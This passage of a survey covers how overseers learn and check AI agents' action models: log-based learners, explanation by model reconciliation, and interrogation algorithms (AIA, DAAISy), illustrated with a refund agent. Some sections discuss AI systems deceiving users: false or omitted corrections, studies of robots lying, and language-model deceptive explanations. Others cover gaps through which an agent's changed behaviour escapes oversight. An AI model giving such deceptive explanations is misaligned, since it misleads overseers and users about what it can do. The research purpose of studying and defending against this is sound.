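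*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its algorithm, SIFT+, learns from traces that contain no states and leave out some action arguments. It invents predicates as SIFT does, uses them to describe unnamed objects as SYNTH does, and then uses those objects to invent further predicates. This process can start because some properties hold of only one object at a time. For example, if "move" names only the destination, SIFT+ can infer that the agent has left its previous location. From extended traces with on average 55% of the usual arguments, SIFT+ learned correct models in all 14 test domains, though one of them took about 31 hours. A related algorithm, SYNTH+, can also use predicates that are visible only near the agent.

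The proof for SIFT+ requires that the agent can always return to its starting state, which the refund agent cannot do after paying out money. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and SIFT+ learned some domains that violate it, including Sokoban. *Representation learning to act and plan* (Bonet and Geffner, 2026), a conference tutorial, reports on a neural network called DIAS that receives the states but only the bare names of the actions. It learned 8 of 13 domains correctly in all ten training runs. It failed every time in the one domain that violates the assumption that every effect changes something.

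### Learning from images

Some systems learn from images of the states. LATPLAN, which Asai and Fukunaga introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to compress each image into a list of yes-or-no values and learns how actions change them. A planner can then start from a new image. Jansen and colleagues point out that the resulting models are opaque, so an overseer cannot read them, and not lifted, so they do not carry over to other sets of objects. ROSAME, a more recent neural system, can learn lifted models from images when someone supplies the predicates. Bonet and Geffner describe the results of learning from images as mixed so far.

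### How good is a learned model?

Researchers long tested their learning algorithms in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues proposed a common benchmark with three groups of metrics in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (2025).

Syntactic metrics compare the learned model with a reference model line by line. Precision is the share of learned preconditions that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference preconditions that the learner found. These metrics are easy to compute but can mislead, because an extra precondition does no harm if it always holds, while one missing line can make every plan invalid.

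Predictive metrics test the model on a sample of states. For applicability, precision is the share of actions permitted by the model that are really possible, and recall is the share of really possible actions that the model permits. Similar metrics cover the predicted effects. Problem-solving metrics count how many problems a planner solves using the model, and how many of its plans fail when executed.

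Stern and colleagues compared four learners on 20 planning domains, with ten training traces for each. Besides SAM and ROSAME, they tested OffLAM, which can handle partly visible states, and NOLAM, which can handle noisy ones. The table gives averages over the 20 domains.

| Learner | Precondition precision | Applicability precision | Applicability recall | Problems solved | False plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
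| SAM | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 80% | 0% |
| OffLAM | 0.92 | >0.99 | 0.99 | 90% | 10% |
| NOLAM | 0.54 | >0.99 | 0.89 | 75% | 5% |
| ROSAME | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 54% | 17% |

None of SAM's plans failed, as its theorem guarantees, although about four in ten of its preconditions were unnecessary. OffLAM solved every problem in 18 domains and none in the other two, where all its plans failed. In one of these, a mining game, the training traces never showed an action deleting a particular fact, so OffLAM left that effect out. SAM had not seen the deletion either, but it required the fact to be absent before the action, so its plans used the action only when there was nothing to delete. ROSAME's weak results are partly due to the test, which was run without noise and without tuning the neural network.

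For an overseer, the most important column is applicability recall, because it shows how much of what an agent can do is missing from the model. SAM's recall averaged 0.89 but varied widely across domains. In TPP, a domain about buying goods at several markets, it was 0.27, so SAM's model ruled out most of the possible actions. None of the metrics gives extra weight to missing actions that would do harm.

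The recall figures also depend on the choice of test states. Stern and colleagues took theirs from runs in which an agent followed a planner's solution and inserted a random action with a probability of 20%, so most of them come from ordinary, purposeful behaviour. They warn that a planner can steer towards states that a model describes wrongly if the error makes the goal easier to reach. A customer trying to get money out of a refund agent has a similar incentive to look for situations that the log doesn't cover.

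## Explaining plans by correcting the user's model (2017–2026)

An accurate action model helps an overseer only if the overseer understands what the model implies for a particular plan. Explainable planning is the study of how planning systems can explain their plans to users. Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni set out its agenda in a 2017 workshop paper. They listed questions users are likely to ask, many of them contrastive, such as "why this action and not that one?". A planner can answer such a question by planning again under the user's alternative and comparing the results.

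### Planning again under the user's alternative

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies this idea to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a moving car. The user questions a plan by suggesting that an action be replaced, banned, or moved earlier or later. The method modifies the model so that every valid plan follows the suggestion. The planner solves the modified problem, and the user sees how the new plan differs from the original.

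Suppose the refund agent's plan for a customer who has paid is to verify, refund and close. An overseer asks why it doesn't close the case before issuing the refund. Replanning with that order gives verify, close, refund, which is just as short, so the original order was arbitrary. If the overseer asks why the agent verifies the customer at all, the planner searches for a plan without that action and finds none. In a model this small, that failure proves that no such plan exists. Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so a planner's failure doesn't prove that no plan exists. Sarwar uses a separate analysis to prove it within set bounds.

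*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveys several kinds of explanation. One traces how each action supports a later one. For example, verifying makes "verified" true, refunding requires it, and the refund is part of the goal. Another, called an excuse, explains why no plan exists by naming a change to the starting facts that would make the goal reachable. If a customer who hasn't paid asks for a refund, the excuse is that a plan would exist if "paid" were true.

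A third kind, the unsolvability certificate, suits an overseer best. It is a set of states that includes the starting state but no goal state, and that no action can leave. For example, the set of all states in which the customer is verified or not refunded certifies that the agent cannot refund an unverified customer. The starting state is in this set. Verifying and closing cannot lead out of it because neither makes "refunded" true or "verified" false, and refunding cannot because it requires "verified". A program can check this action by action without repeating the planner's search. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that real certificates can be too complicated for end users.

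### Model reconciliation

All these answers draw on the system's own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) compares such explanations to a soliloquy because they ignore what the listener believes. The paper proposes model reconciliation instead, in which the system tells users which parts of their picture of it to correct.

The method works with two models, the system's model *M*<sub>S</sub> and the user's model *M*<sub>U</sub>. Each includes the actions, their costs, the starting state and the goal. Let *C*(*π*, *M*) be the cost of plan *π* in model *M*, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and let *C*\*(*M*) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan needs explaining if

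*C*(*π*, *M*<sub>S</sub>) = *C*\*(*M*<sub>S</sub>) but *C*(*π*, *M*<sub>U</sub>) > *C*\*(*M*<sub>U</sub>),

meaning that it is optimal for the system but looks wasteful or impossible to the user. A full explanation is a set of corrections that turns *M*<sub>U</sub> into a model *M′* with *C*(*π*, *M′*) = *C*\*(*M′*). Each correction adds or removes one line, such as a precondition, and has to agree with the system's model.

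Suppose each action of the refund agent counts as one step. A user who doesn't know that refunds need verification expects two steps, refund and close, but sees three. Adding the precondition "verified" to refund in the user's model is enough to explain the extra step. In the corrected model, the two-step plan fails and no working plan is shorter than the agent's.

A program finds the smallest set of corrections by starting from the user's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on. After each attempt, it runs a planner to check whether the plan has become optimal. With *n* differences there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible models, so the search soon becomes slow. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Two or three corrections were enough to explain the plan in the block-stacking problems with ten differences, but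 a delivery domain with five differences needed four or five.

### Explanations that later facts undo

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected model, and they call the shortest such explanation minimally complete. (The previous section used "completeness" in a different sense, for learned models.) A minimally complete explanation may stop being complete when the user learns another fact, even a true one.

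Suppose the user of the refund agent also falsely believes that closing a case includes an identity check and that the agent cannot refund a closed case. The table shows what the user expects after different corrections.

| What the user has learned | Shortest plan in the user's model | Does the agent's plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | refund, close | no |
| refunds need verification | verify, refund, close | yes |
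| refunds need verification; the agent can refund closed cases | close, refund | no |
| refunds need verification; closing does not verify | verify, refund, close | yes |
| all three facts | verify, refund, close | yes |

The first correction is minimally complete, but it fails once the user learns that closed cases are open to refunds. An explanation is monotonic if it stays complete whatever else the user learns from the system's model. The shortest monotonic explanation here has two corrections, that refunds need verification and that closing does not verify. The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the system's model and looking for the largest set of differences that the explanation can safely leave out. In the block-stacking tests, monotonic explanations had three to five corrections instead of two or three.

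Neither explanation includes the fact that the agent can pay out money on a closed case. Once the other two corrections are made, this fact doesn't affect whether the three-step plan is optimal, so the search leaves it out. An overseer could therefore receive a correct, monotonic explanation and still be wrong about what the agent can do. A list of all differences between the user's model and the agent's would avoid this. Chakraborti and colleagues consider such lists too long for everyday use, but the length may be worth it for an audit.

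### Tests with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside follows its plans on an old map. Rubble may block paths that the old map shows as free, so the robot's map and the commander's map represent the two models.

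In the first experiment, 22 people took the robot's role and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve had to show that the plans were correct and optimal, and they mostly reported every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People seem to explain plans by correcting each other's maps, but many participants also added comments in their own words, and some compared the plan's cost with that of other routes.

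In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. They could also skip a plan without losing points. Each received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly, whether they saw all the differences, a minimally complete explanation or only the differences concerning the plan's own actions. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

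About a third of the time, participants paid for an explanation even though the plan was optimal on their own map. This points to a weakness in the theory, which assumes users can work out the best plan as well as the system can. A real overseer may have a correct model and still not see that a plan follows from it.

The study was small, and almost all the participants were under 32. The experimenters had drawn the commander's map, so they knew the user's model exactly. The accuracy figures cover only people who asked for an explanation, which makes it hard to tell how much the explanations helped. Trust was higher, but every explanation matched the robot's map, so the study did not test whether people would have noticed a false one.

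### When nobody knows the user's model

Outside the laboratory, the system has to guess what its user believes. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes several ways to do this. One is to keep a set of possible user models and look for corrections that work for all of them, which also lets the system explain a plan to several people at once. Another is to infer the user's model from what the user asks. Someone who asks "why not just refund and close?" presumably thinks the agent can refund an unverified customer.

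A third approach needs no explicit model of the user. It learns from people's reactions to predict whether someone who knows certain facts about the system will find a given step reasonable, then looks for facts that would make the step seem reasonable. This makes the method easier to apply, but it predicts what people will accept rather than what is true.

A long explanation can also overwhelm its reader. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) deliver the corrections in parts while the robot carries out its plan. A later correction can make an earlier step look wrong. One of their methods prevents this by searching backwards from the robot's model, as the search for monotonic explanations does. In a simulated rover task, people found the divided explanations less mentally demanding and preferred them to the alternatives.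 But an overseer who must approve a refund needs the relevant corrections before deciding.

### Explaining opaque systems in the user's concepts

Model reconciliation compares two readable models. Many systems, such as a neural network that has learned to play a video game, have no readable model. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) explain the decisions of such systems in concepts that the user supplies. Their method needs a simulator, or another internal model, that shows what an action would do in a given state. For each concept, such as "skull on the left", the user can provide examples of states where it holds and states where it doesn't. The method trains a classifier on these examples to recognise the concept in new states.

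One of their test cases is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to reach a key. The system plans to jump over a skull, and the user asks why it doesn't simply walk left. The simulator shows that walking left fails, and the method looks for the missing precondition in four steps:

1. It lists the concepts that are absent in the state where the action failed.
2. It samples nearby states, for instance by random walks from states in the two plans.
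3. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, it crosses off every listed concept that is absent there, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. It reports one of the remaining concepts. Here, the move failed because "skull not on left" was false.

SAM, the safe learner from the previous section, uses much the same reasoning but tries to learn whole actions. Sreedharan and colleagues need only the one line that answers the user's question, and that line only has to hold near the relevant states. If the user's alternative works but costs more, the method instead gives a lower bound on the cost of some of the alternative's steps. In a version of the game with an added attack action, attacking the skull costs at least 500, while the system's entire plan costs 20.

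If the method rules out every concept, it reports that the user's vocabulary cannot explain the failure. A wrong concept that survives is harder to notice. Suppose a refund agent turns down a customer because the order is too old, but nobody has supplied a concept for the order's age. The customer also happens to be unverified. If every successful refund in the sample went to a verified customer, the method will wrongly give the missing verification as the reason. To limit such mistakes, Sreedharan and colleagues estimate their confidence in each explanation, allowing for classifier errors, and withhold any that falls below a set threshold.

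The simulator also shows only what is possible. If the payment tool accepts any customer, an overseer has to sample the refund agent's decisions to find out whether the agent requires verification.

### When the user is right

Model reconciliation changes only the user's model, but sometimes the error is in the system's model. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, define model repair as changing an existing model until it meets given constraints. The constraint may be that a problem becomes solvable, or that a particular plan works, fails or is optimal. By this definition, model reconciliation repairs the user's model so that the system's plan becomes optimal in it. The survey also describes RADAR, a decision-support system that lets users override parts of its model that an explanation has brought to their attention.

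Repair could help an overseer whose learned model contradicts a new record. Suppose refunds require an open case in the model, but the log shows the agent verifying a customer, closing the case and then issuing a refund. Deleting the refund action's precondition "not closed" would make this run possible. Deleting the effect "closed" from the close action would too, and is just as small a change, but it would be wrong. Repair methods often look for the fewest changes. Even deciding whether a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Bercher and colleagues say that how to choose between repaired models needs more research. In this example, checking whether the case was closed before the refund would settle the choice.

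*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) describes a system in which the user and the robot can correct each other. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it cannot grasp the "greenish cup", a language model identifies the action and the object, then searches the robot's records. It checks whether the records include this kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the robot has located the object, and whether a precondition is missing. The system gives the first mismatch it finds as the explanation, so it doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs.

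If the user disagrees, for example by saying that the microwave is open, the system can overwrite the robot's belief. This makes sense when the user can see the microwave. It would be dangerous in a refund agent, where a customer could get past the verification check that protects the company by replying "but I am verified".

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained all cases in which the robot hadn't located an object, and 79% of those in which a precondition was missing. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. One of the researchers graded the answers, as did the language model that had produced them, and their grades largely agreed. The researchers did not run a user study.

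### The missing model of the system

The language model in this experiment only translated between everyday speech and the robot's explicit models. Without access to those models, it was considerably less accurate, even when given the camera image. A language-model agent has no such models to consult, and its account of its actions can be unreliable.

A learned capability model, of the kind described in a later section, could fill the gap. But model reconciliation treats the system's model as the truth, and a learned model may be wrong. Suppose SAM has learned from a limited log that refunds require an open case. The explanation would then wrongly "correct" an overseer who rightly believes that the agent can refund closed cases. It would be more trustworthy if it marked which of its statements the evidence has confirmed and which are only consistent with the log.

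Even with a correct model, the method explains only why a plan is optimal. It assumes that the system chose the plan for that reason, which is true of an optimal planner but not necessarily of a language-model agent. The refund agent may verify customers because its instructions mention verification first, or because similar conversations in its training data mentioned it first. In either case, telling the overseer that refunds need verification makes the plan look sensible but doesn't show whether the agent would still verify the next customer under pressure.

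### False explanations that people accept

Model reconciliation ends when the plan makes sense to the user, even if the user's model is still inaccurate. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that their explanations stay honest only because every correction must agree with the system's model. Without this rule, a planner could search for whichever false correction most easily justified its plan.

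Suppose the refund agent reads a customer's entire purchase history before every refund, although nothing requires it. The extra step looks suspicious, and no true correction to the user's model can make it look necessary, but a single invented precondition, that refunds require a review of past purchases, can. Even when a true explanation exists, allowing false corrections never makes the shortest explanation longer, because the true corrections are still available, and it may make it shorter, so a search for the shortest explanation may favour lies.

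Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people what they thought of such explanations. In their rescue scenario, one teammate takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several paths. An honest explanation would have to list all the blockages, but the teammate could explain the route in one sentence by falsely claiming that a certain door is blocked. Different groups judged a person lying to a person, a robot lying to a person, and a person lying to a robot.

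Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, most clearly when the victim was a robot, in which case about 60% approved. The approval disappeared when the victim was a person who would later find out. Across the survey's scenarios, people tended to be clearly for or against misleading a teammate, and when the victim was human, it made little difference whether the deceiver was a person or a robot. Participants also judged a true but simplified explanation that had played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% objected when the teammates were human, and support was even higher when a robot gave the explanation. This should worry an overseer, because people may welcome a true explanation that doesn't reveal how the agent reached its decision.

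The survey measured attitudes to an imaginary emergency and did not test whether people can detect a false explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this with a randomised trial in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*. Deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This suggests that an explanation's persuasiveness is a poor guide to its truth, although the trial wasn't about plans.

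An AI system can deceive users even when it is meant to help them. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to encourage healthy eating. According to the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, the approach that learns from people's reactions may produce whatever explanations users find satisfying, whether true or not.

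The proposed safeguards are mostly ethical. Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that the problem calls for public debate about acceptable behaviour rather than better algorithms. They look to medicine, where ethical rules allow placebos only in rare cases, when the condition responds well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient has a strong need for some prescription. They also ask what it would mean for a user to consent to deception, and caution that people don't have the same relationship with a machine as with a doctor. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, call for systems that understand people's beliefs and values without exploiting them to cause harm.

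The only technical safeguard is the rule from 2017 that corrections must be true to the system's model. A system can break this rule, and even one that follows it can mislead by omission, for example by not mentioning that the agent can refund closed cases. An overseer who relies on the agent for both the explanation and the model behind it cannot check either. Testing the agent independently helps. If the agent claims that refunds require a review of past purchases, the overseer can block access to the purchase history in a test environment and see whether the refund still goes through.

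## Learning an agent's model by questioning it (2019–2022)

An overseer has to think of tests such as blocking the refund agent's access to the purchase history. Learning a complete action model this way would take many tests and a method for choosing them. Gil's EXPO ran experiments only after something had gone wrong. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) introduced an algorithm that designs the whole series of tests itself. They published the final version in 2021 as the agent interrogation algorithm (AIA). It treats the agent as a black box, using the agent's responses to tests but not its code or internal workings.

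### Fourteen billion candidates

For each pair of an action and a proposition, a model specifies whether the action requires the proposition to be true, requires it to be false, or doesn't depend on it, and whether the action then makes it true, makes it false, or leaves it unchanged. This gives nine combinations, but two are redundant, which leaves seven. An action that requires "paid" to be true and then makes it true has the same effect as one that requires it to be true and leaves it unchanged. The same holds for an action that requires "paid" to be false and then makes it false.

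The refund agent has three actions and four propositions, which makes 12 pairs and 7<sup>12</sup> possible models, or about 14 billion. One more proposition, such as "the customer is a member", would multiply that number by 343. Nobody can check so many models one at a time. Asking the agent about every line of its model wouldn't help much either, because, as Verma and colleagues point out, many agents can run an action in a simulator without knowing its preconditions and effects.

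### What the algorithm needs and what it asks

AIA has three main inputs. The first is the user's vocabulary, which the agent doesn't need to know. Each predicate in it comes with a small program that tests whether the predicate holds in a given simulator state. The second is the agent's instruction set, which lists the names of its actions and the kinds of objects they apply to. The third is a simulator in which the agent can execute plans. Verma and colleagues consider these requirements modest, since developers already test AI systems in simulators and have to publish a system's instruction set for anyone to use it.

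All the tests have the same form, the plan-outcome query. It consists of a starting state *s*<sub>I</sub> and a plan *π*, and the answer has two parts:

⟨*s*<sub>I</sub>, *π*⟩ → ⟨*ℓ*, *s*<sub>F</sub>⟩.

Here *ℓ* is the number of steps the agent could execute before it got stuck, and *s*<sub>F</sub> is the state it ended up in. For example, a query could start with a customer who has paid and proved their identity, and tell the agent to issue two refunds in a row. The constructed agent would complete one step and end with "paid", "verified" and "refunded" true, which shows that the second refund is impossible. Because the queries run in a simulator, an overseer can send the agent as many unverified customers as necessary without losing any money.

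### Settling one line of the refund model

AIA divides the model into places, each a combination of a proposition, an action and a position (precondition or effect). The refund agent's model has 24 places. AIA starts with all of them open and fills them one at a time, considering three candidates for each: the proposition appears there as true, as false, or not at all.

Suppose AIA is filling the place for "verified" in the precondition of refund, and can start the simulator with a customer who has only paid or with one who has also proved their identity. In both cases the plan is a single refund. The table shows how many steps each candidate predicts and how many each of the two versions of the agent would execute.

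| | Start: paid | Start: paid, verified |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: refund requires "verified" | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate: refund requires "not verified" | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate: refund does not depend on "verified" | 1 | 1 |
| Careful agent | 0 | 1 |
| Careless agent | 1 | 1 |

The careless agent pays the unverified customer, which contradicts the first candidate. With this one answer, AIA can discard about 4 billion of the 14 billion models: every model that contains this line, whatever the other 23 places hold. The second query removes the models in which refunds require an unverified customer.

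The careful agent refuses the first request. While other places are still open, a refusal could have some other cause, such as a missing payment, so AIA eliminates nothing yet. It searches a stock of sample states for one in which the refund works, then tests the conditions that differ between the two states, one at a time. In this example only "verified" differs, so refund must require it.

Two queries are thus enough to tell the careful agent from the careless one, which no log of verified customers could do.

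If the simulator runs the plan without giving the agent a choice, both versions give the same answers, and the learned model describes only the payment software. To find out whether the agent itself insists on verification, the overseer needs a setup that lets the agent decline a step.

### Finding a query with a planner

In the table, it is easy to see which starting state separates the candidates. AIA finds such queries automatically by turning the search into a planning problem, in which two candidate models run side by side. Every proposition appears twice, once for each model. An action is available if at least one of the models permits it. If both do, each copy of the state changes as its own model predicts. If only one does, a special proposition called a flag becomes true. The goal is

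flag ∨ ∃*p* (*p*<sub>1</sub> ≠ *p*<sub>2</sub>),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two copies of a proposition *p*. The goal is reached as soon as the models disagree, either about whether an action is possible or about what it does. An ordinary planner solves the problem, and its plan becomes the query.

The plan always ends with the action being tested, because the two models differ only in how they describe that action. Earlier steps bring the agent into a state where the difference matters. For example, if the only available starting state is a case in which the customer has just paid, testing whether the agent can close a refunded case requires the plan verify, refund, close. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, no query needed more than three steps.

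### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when some plan-outcome query can distinguish the two candidates. They also prove that AIA never discards a correct candidate, and that it always stops and returns models functionally equivalent to the agent's own. It may return several if no query can tell them apart. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of predicates times the number of actions, even though the number of possible models grows exponentially.

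In Aineto and Scala's terms, such a model is both sound and complete, which no learner can guarantee from an arbitrary log. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, attribute the difference to the queries, which change one condition and show the result. Some log-based learners try to remove coincidental preconditions by deleting those that no action ever changes, such as the colour of a robot's starting location. This fails if the robot also has an action for painting, but a query that starts from a location of another colour shows whether the colour is a real precondition.

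AIA's guarantees hold only under certain conditions. *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) describes AIA's setting as stationary, fully observable and deterministic. This means the agent must not change during the tests, the simulator must show the complete state, and an action must always have the same outcome in the same state. The agent's behaviour must also fit a STRIPS-like model written in the user's vocabulary. If that vocabulary lacks a relevant predicate, such as an order's age, no correct model exists for AIA to find. The procedure after a refusal needs a sample state in which the action works, so actions that work only in rare situations can also be a problem.

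Determinism matters a great deal because AIA settles each line on very few answers. Suppose the careful agent gives in to one unverified customer in twenty. If it refuses during the test, the learned model rules out such refunds altogether. If it gives in, AIA permanently discards the line that is right 95% of the time. Repeating the query would expose the inconsistency, but the program stores every answer and reuses it when the same query recurs.

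AIA also depends on the agent's answers being true. Verma and Srivastava's early workshop version, *Learning Generalized Models by Interrogating Black-Box Autonomous Agents*, compares the method to a job interview and assumes that the agent always answers truthfully. Using a simulator reduces the need for trust, because AIA can observe what the agent does instead of relying on what it says. But as Verma and colleagues acknowledge, errors in the simulator carry over into the model. Any difference between the agent's behaviour in the simulator and in real use would also cause errors in the model.

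An agent's model would be easier to learn if the agent could explain its failures. Verma and Srivastava's 2021 paper on causal models proposes action-precondition queries, which the agent answers by naming the preconditions that were not satisfied. Two queries per action are enough, one in a state where the action fails and one in a state where it succeeds. This shifts work to the agent, which may have to try the action in every possible state if it doesn't know its own model. It also means relying on the agent's account of itself. A later section covers how well language models predict their own success.

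### Tests on planners with hidden models

Verma and colleagues tested AIA on agents whose correct models they already knew. Each agent was a program that ran one of ten standard models from the international planning competitions, and AIA had no access to that model. None of the agents was a language model. AIA learned all ten models correctly.

| Domain | Predicates, as applied to action parameters | Actions | Queries |
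|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot carrying balls) | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 9 | 4 | 48 |
| Miconic (a passenger lift) | 10 | 4 | 39 |
| Satellite | 17 | 5 | 41 |
| Parking | 18 | 4 | 63 |
| Logistics (trucks, aircraft, packages) | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Termes (robots building towers) | 22 | 7 | 134 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 83 | 17 | 357 |
| Freecell (a card game) | 100 | 10 | 535 |

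Freecell has up to 2,000 places to fill, and AIA needed far fewer queries than that. The refund agent is about as large as Gripper, so a few dozen queries would probably be enough. In nine of the domains, a query took less than 25 milliseconds on average. Freecell took 2.24 seconds per query, or about 20 minutes in total, mostly because planning gets harder as the vocabulary grows.

In a second experiment, the agents played two small computer games, Sokoban and Doors, and reported states as images. The researchers wrote an image classifier for each predicate. AIA again found the correct models, using an average of 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. The simple graphics made classification easy, and Verma and colleagues left noisy recognition to future work.

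These results confirm that the algorithm works as proved when the theorems' conditions hold. They can't show whether other agents meet those conditions, because every agent in the main experiment was built with a STRIPS-like model. A language-model agent would have no hidden model to compare the algorithm's answer with.

### A comparison with passive learning

Verma and colleagues used FAMA, which learns from recorded traces, as a baseline. *Learning action models with minimal observability* (Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia, 2019) describes FAMA, which was designed for very incomplete records. It can learn even when it sees only the first and last state of a run and none of the actions. Like AIA, FAMA uses a planner, but it does so to build and check the model. One set of artificial actions adds preconditions and effects to an empty model, and another checks the model by replaying the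 traces. If a plan completes the replay, the resulting model is consistent with all the traces.

FAMA received random traces of three actions each. It sometimes got close to the correct model sooner than AIA did, but its accuracy rose and fell as it received more traces, because some traces suggested preconditions that were only coincidences. A user without the correct model could not have known when to stop adding traces. With AIA, the number of settled places shows how much work remains.

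FAMA also ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, and it failed on Termes, whose actions have negative preconditions that FAMA's version of STRIPS doesn't allow.

The comparison favours AIA because it could choose its tests, whereas FAMA had to learn from short random traces. The results are therefore better evidence of the value of access to the agent than of the quality of either algorithm.

### Testing only what may have changed

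An update to an agent can make its learned model obsolete. Rerunning AIA from the beginning is wasteful if only a few lines of the model have changed. DAAISy (Differential Assessment of AI Systems), introduced in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022), starts from the old model and a few observations of the updated agent, then queries the agent only about the parts of the model that look doubtful.

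DAAISy first looks for things the agent has become able to do. It compares each observed step with the old model and marks every line that the step contradicts. If the old model requires verification for refunds and the new log contains a refund to an unverified customer, that line is no longer correct. Sometimes the log is also enough to correct the line. If it contains successful refunds to both verified and unverified customers, verification can't be a precondition, and DAAISy doesn't need to query the agent about it.

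Abilities the agent has lost are harder to notice, because a record of successful steps doesn't show what would have failed. DAAISy detects these losses from detours. It requires the agent to be in an "optimal planning mode", in which it always takes the shortest route. If the old model allows a shorter route between two observed states than the one the agent took, the agent must have lost an ability.

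Suppose the refund agent has a fourth action that reopens a closed case, and an update stops the agent from refunding closed cases. To pay a verified customer whose case is closed, the agent now has to reopen the case, issue the refund and close the case again. Under the old model, the refund alone leads to the same final state. The refund is the first action in the old plan that differs from what the agent did, so DAAISy marks all eight of the refund action's places as doubtful.

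DAAISy then treats the marked places as open and fills them much as AIA does, by comparing three candidates for each. If the log includes a successful execution of the action in question, the query can be simple. DAAISy takes the state before that execution, removes the proposition it is investigating, and asks the agent to try the action again from the changed state.

A single query that starts with a closed case and asks for a refund can also settle the choice between the two equally small model repairs in the previous section. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) points out that the term "model repair" assumes the set of actions was faulty. After an update, though, the old model may have accurately described an agent that has since become worse. An overseer should therefore look at the list of changes as well as the new model.

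### Cost and accuracy after an update

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy in six competition domains. They used the competition's own model as the updated agent and randomly altered it to create the outdated models. DAAISy received only one observed run of ten steps per domain. The table shows the average number of queries when half of all places had changed. AIA's figures count the queries it needed to match DAAISy's accuracy.

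| Domain | Places | AIA | DAAISy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Miconic | 36 | 32 | 7.7 |
| Satellite | 50 | 34 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

DAAISy needed between a fifth and just under half as many queries as AIA. It needed more when the agent had changed more, so a small update takes few queries to check.

The savings make the learned model less accurate. AIA always ended with the correct model if it ran to completion. DAAISy produced almost correct models for Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40% of the places had changed. When more than half had changed, it got at least 70% of the places right in five of the six domains, and at least 50% in all six even when every place was different. For comparison, an outdated model with half its places changed is 50% right before anyone asks a question. Nayyar and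 colleagues leave open how much must change before it is better to start again with AIA.

Almost all the remaining errors are in places that DAAISy leaves unchanged because no observation there conflicts with the old model. It finds the right value for any place it marks. Its theorem therefore guarantees only that the new model agrees with all observations and answers. Some finite set of observations would reveal every change, but an overseer can't tell whether a given log contains such a set.

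This is a serious gap for the refund agent. If an update removes the verification check, that counts as a new ability, and DAAISy detects it only if the log includes a refund to an unverified customer. Otherwise the overseer will still believe the check is in place.

The opposite change can also escape detection. If a careless agent starts to require verification, it will verify, refund and close, and the customer ends up verified. The old model also needs three steps to reach that state, so there is no detour. This error is less dangerous because the old model overstates what the agent can do. Looking for detours makes sense for a planner that can guarantee the shortest route, but a language-model agent cannot, and an extra step may mean only that it was being thorough.

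The experiments also altered the models at random, but a real update may change many related lines at once or slightly alter the agent's behaviour everywhere. A later section covers the evidence on how language-model agents change.

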